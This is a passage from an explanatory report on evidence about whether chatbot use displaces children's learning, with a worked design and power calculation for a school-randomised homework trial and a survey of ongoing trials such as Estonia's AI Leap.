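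Overall, they conclude that students probably learn more by having AI explain something unfamiliar than by having it do their assignments, though neither use helps consistently. The studies' results also conflict on which designs work. Turkish pupils did better with a chatbot that withheld answers, but in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who got hints first. Among 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about study strategies to a chatbot made no significant difference to their learning.

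None of the 52 studies establishes a long-term gain. The gains that lasted were measured in follow-up tests three days to a week later. In one study, 85 Brazilian business undergraduates took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had prepared with ChatGPT scored lower than those who had used ordinary study materials.

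## Designing a study that could detect a lasting loss

A follow-up after 45 days counts as long in research on AI and learning, yet displacement might take years to show. Suppose a research team wants to know whether doing mathematics homework with chatbots leaves 11-year-olds weaker at the subject a year later. It has 60 secondary schools, each with 100 first-year pupils.

### What to assign by lottery

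The team should randomise whole schools, because classmates share tools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* randomised individual pupils and blocked the control group from the relevant material on the Medly platform, but those pupils could still look at a friend's screen. This matters little over four weeks of revision but a good deal over a year. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends assigning by school or village for this reason.

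Researchers could vary pupils' access to AI, the design of the tool, or the rules for using it. Giving pupils free chatbot licences would change little, since most can already use a chatbot for free. Comparing a chatbot that gives hints with an ordinary one would leave no group working without AI.

A study could assign 60 schools by lottery to one of two homework rules. In 30 schools, pupils spend one school year doing their mathematics homework in a supervised half-hour at the end of the day, on paper and without devices. The other 30 schools set the same worksheets to do at home, where pupils can use any tools they like. If chatbots displace skill, pupils in the supervised schools should be better at mathematics by the end of the year.

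Supervision could also help for reasons unrelated to AI, such as quiet or an adult who answers questions. The team can partly address this by telling supervisors not to teach and by checking whether the gain is larger in schools where pupils used chatbots most before the trial.

### Two tests and a record of use

Everyone sits an invigilated paper test at the end of the year. The supervised schools then go back to ordinary homework, and everyone sits another test a year later. The second test shows whether any gap has closed or widened.

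If the gap between the supervised pupils and the others closed, it would be hard to tell why. The others might have recovered, or the supervised pupils might have gone back to chatbots and fallen to the same level, since the estimated loss in the Chinese county levelled off after about six months of use. Keeping half of the supervised schools on the rule for a second year would help to distinguish these explanations, although it would leave fewer schools in each comparison.

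The team also needs to know how much the rule changed pupils' use of AI, but people's estimates of their own screen use match device logs poorly. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, by Bartos, Cahlikova and colleagues, describes a registered trial that faces this problem. It tests a classroom AI tool for 13- and 14-year-olds in 124 Czech and Slovak schools. The tool records logins, messages and time spent, but only in the schools that have it. The researchers must rely on pupils' reports in the control schools, so they plan to check how well reports match the logs in the treated group.

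In the homework trial, the team could ask a random sample of families in both groups to allow logging on the child's devices, since logs of a school's own tool would miss the private chatbots the trial is about. Usage data cannot replace the tests, because heavy use of a tool does not show that outcomes improved, as J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) points out.

### An analysis plan fixed in advance

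Before the first test, the team publishes an analysis plan with one main outcome, the mathematics score on the second test, and one main estimate, the intention-to-treat effect adjusted for earlier scores. Without such a plan, researchers could test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if the rule does nothing.

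The Czech and Slovak plan is more detailed than most. It specifies three main hypotheses, the correction for testing all three, what the researchers will do if more pupils drop out of one group than another, and the starting number for the software that draws the lottery, so that others can reproduce the draw. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, treat transparency and repeatability as a separate principle, alongside the four kinds of validity that social scientists usually check.

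### The smallest loss the trial could see

A trial can miss a real effect because schools differ by luck. The smallest effect it has a good chance of detecting is roughly:

Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √( (1 − *R*²) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*) ÷ (*P* × (1 − *P*) × *J*) )

Here *J* is the number of schools, *n* the number of pupils tested in each, and *P* the share of schools treated. *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and *R*² is the share of the variation that pupils' earlier scores explain, assumed to be the same between schools as within them. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

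Suppose 15% of the variation lies between schools and earlier scores explain 70%. Then:

- Variation left to chance: 0.30 × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 100) = 0.0476
- Divided by 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15: 0.00317
- Square root: 0.056
- Times 2.8: **0.16 SD**

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between schools, so testing 200 pupils in each school instead of 100 would hardly help. Using earlier scores helps far more. Without them, the smallest effect the trial could detect would be 0.29 SD. Randomising the same 6,000 pupils individually within their schools would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.04 SD, but it would not prevent classmates from sharing.

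Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many schools. To detect 0.03 SD, the yearly loss that Gentzkow and Shapiro could rule out for preschool television, the team would need about 1,660 schools and 166,000 pupils.

### When the rule changes little

These figures are averages over all pupils in a school, including those who never used a chatbot for homework and those who get round the rule. If supervision changes AI use for only 40% of pupils and has no effect on the rest, an average effect of 0.16 SD means an effect of 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4 SD among that 40%.

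| Trial | Smallest detectable average effect | Equivalent effect if use changes for 40% of pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 60 schools of 100 pupils | 0.16 SD | 0.4 SD |
| 60 schools of 100, no earlier scores | 0.29 SD | 0.7 SD |
| 240 schools of 100 | 0.08 SD | 0.2 SD |
| 1,660 schools of 100 | 0.03 SD | 0.075 SD |

The 60-school trial would probably detect a loss as large as the one on the Chinese monthly exams. The researchers put that loss at 1.4 SD, which is about 0.7 SD when measured against the spread of marks in a single subject. The trial would probably miss a loss as small as the Turkish one (0.19 SD) or the average loss on the Chinese entrance exams (about 0.2 SD). Detecting those would take around 240 schools.

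Increasing the difference in AI use between the groups is usually cheaper than adding schools. If the rule changed use for 80% of pupils instead of 40%, the study would need only a quarter as many schools to detect the same loss among the affected pupils. The team would therefore do better to spend money on making supervision work in every school than on recruiting another twenty.

### A chatbot that changes during the trial

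Recruiting schools takes about half a year, the rule runs for one year and the second test comes a year later, by which time pupils will be using different chatbots. The Center for Global Development notes that the model, the product and the user all keep changing, so a one-off evaluation can go out of date. Its playbook advises evaluators to test a single frozen version, or a few labelled ones, and to keep a group without the product. Freezing a version is possible when a company tests its own tutor, but researchers can't freeze the chatbots on pupils' phones.

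IDinsight, a research organisation, argues that randomised trials are not too slow for AI. Its playbook suggests measuring a product's impact once, using quick comparisons between versions as the product changes, and repeating the full evaluation when enough has changed. That works well for improving an AI tutor, but quick comparisons cannot reveal a loss that takes a year to appear. The playbook also suggests predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures, but this requires data on how the two are related, and almost no such data exist for children and AI.

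Randomising a rule makes a trial less dependent on any one version of an AI model. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) took a similar approach with 7,200 students over three semesters. It encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and students' scores on supervised exams improved. Because the result is about a way of introducing AI, it should stay relevant longer than a finding about one chatbot. Likewise, a supervised homework hour will mean much the same in 2029 as in 2026, even if the AI it protects pupils from has become more capable.

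### Scarce controls and shifting tests

A trial that compares AI users with children who have never used AI may soon be impossible, at least among teenagers. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites a survey in which 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning by early 2024. The few who abstain are likely to be unusual in their ability, motivation or parents. The homework trial doesn't rely on them, because its control group is ordinary pupils doing what they normally do. But it measures only what pupils gain when schools protect their practice for a year, not what they lost in the years before.

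What schools test may also change. Plantera writes in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, an article for Estonia's e-Governance Academy, that PISA will measure media literacy alongside AI literacy for the first time in 2029. If a country's mathematics exam started to allow chatbots, the national figures could hide a continuing loss in unaided algebra. The team can guard against this by putting the same unaided questions in both tests and reporting any test with AI separately. A larger sample won't settle whether unaided algebra still matters, because that depends on what schools are for.

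### Assigning a suspected harm

It would be hard to justify giving 11-year-olds a chatbot that does their homework just to measure how much skill they lose. Randomly assigning a protective rule avoids this problem, since no child gets more AI than before. But if the team believes the rule works, it is withholding something useful from 30 schools.

Researchers often deal with this by giving the control group the treatment later. The Czech and Slovak trial does so. Its control schools were due to get the tool in September 2026, three months after the final tests, so the trial cannot cleanly measure longer-term effects, a limitation stated in its registration. Bartos and colleagues hope to learn something about those effects by comparing schools assigned to early access with the rest, since they expect the early schools to use the tool more. In the homework trial, the control schools would have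 to wait until after the second test. The team could agree in advance to end the wait if the first test showed a very large gap, though it would then lose its evidence on whether the gap lasted.

Caution can also leave a gap in the evidence on younger children, where the concern is greatest. Laura Kalda, chief operations officer of Estonia's national AI programme for schools, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is waiting for an impact study before it approaches primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The Estonian trial covers pupils aged 16 to 18, who learned to read and calculate before chatbots arrived, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about seven-year-olds.

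### Estonia's national trial

That programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), built its learning app with OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers. The app runs on ChatGPT but steers pupils towards finding answers themselves. Pupils in grades 10 and 11 got access from late January 2026. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the university is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI that combines chat logs with standardised tests and tracks motivation and persistence.

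Sources differ on the trial's size and timing. OpenAI's newsletter *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial of roughly 20,000 pupils, while slides from TI-Hüpe (2026) list more than 9,000 pupils in the research, so the larger figure may count everyone with access. Apolitical expected findings in 2026, but the slides schedule interim results for the 2026/27 school year and impact results for 2027/28.

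Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains what the trial randomizes. This matters because AI Leap offered the app to upper secondary schools across the country from the start. If the trial randomizes only which version of the app pupils get, or when they get it, it will compare kinds of AI help and will not show whether AI help displaces learning.

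Low use will make any effect harder to detect. By May 2026 the programme had invited 19,674 pupils, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705, or 29% of those invited, used the app that month. In a small survey, some pupils complained that the app asks too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. On the assumptions used above, a trial that split all 156 of the country's upper secondary schools into two equal groups could have detected an average effect of about 0.10 SD, which would require an effect of about 0.34 SD among the 29% who used the app.

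Pupils without the app would probably use ordinary ChatGPT instead. If the two groups scored the same, the app might be harmless, or it might be displacing as much learning as ChatGPT does. To tell these apart, the trial would need a group that actually uses less AI. AI Leap, however, planned to expand to 38,000 pupils in 2026/27, including those in vocational schools.

OpenAI is also the model's supplier, a partner in the trial and the developer of the tools for measuring learning. These tools classify and score pupils' conversations and deliver some standardised tests through ChatGPT. The conversation scores may show whether pupils think harder while using the app, but not what they can do without it.

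### Other school trials under way

*Bridging the Gap* (2026) is a trial of Eedi's AI mathematics tutor in state schools in English-speaking Britain. It covers the 2026–27 school year, with about 236 classes, 5,900 pupils and a standardised mathematics test. If the trial assigns whole classes by lottery, and classes differ as much as the schools in the worked example, it could detect a modest average loss of about 0.09 SD after a year.

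Larger trials don't necessarily measure displacement better. *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl et al., 2026) registers a trial in 400 Dominican secondary schools, enough to detect about 0.06 SD if the schools split evenly into two groups of the size used above. But the lottery gives AI platforms to mathematics teachers, so the results will mostly reflect changes in teaching. *The effect of AI-enhanced instruction on students' learning* (Azmat and Lobut, 2025) is an ongoing study of a French government app for grade 10 whose main feature is adaptive practice.

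The strongest contrast is a much smaller Chinese trial. In *Learning with Machines*, Chen et al. (2026) assign ninth-graders in eight rural schools to daily two-hour sessions with Doubao, one of the chatbots that pupils in the Chinese county used on their own. The sessions follow six fixed steps, so the trial could show how Doubao affects pupils when adults control its use.

England may produce the most direct evidence on displacement. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI* commissions studies of learning and cognition, with particular attention to disadvantaged pupils and first findings expected in 2027. Chantler-Hicks reported in *Schools Week* that the government also plans to trial AI tutoring tools, which it says could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. Once a tool reaches that many children,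 it becomes much harder to assign access by lottery for a long trial.

*AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes following pupils from middle school through high school and beyond. A lottery would either decide which schools get the system or set the order in which all of them adopt it. Schools are more likely to accept the second plan, but the untreated group shrinks at every step, and by the time the oldest pupils finish school there may be nobody left to compare them with. The proposal has no results yet.
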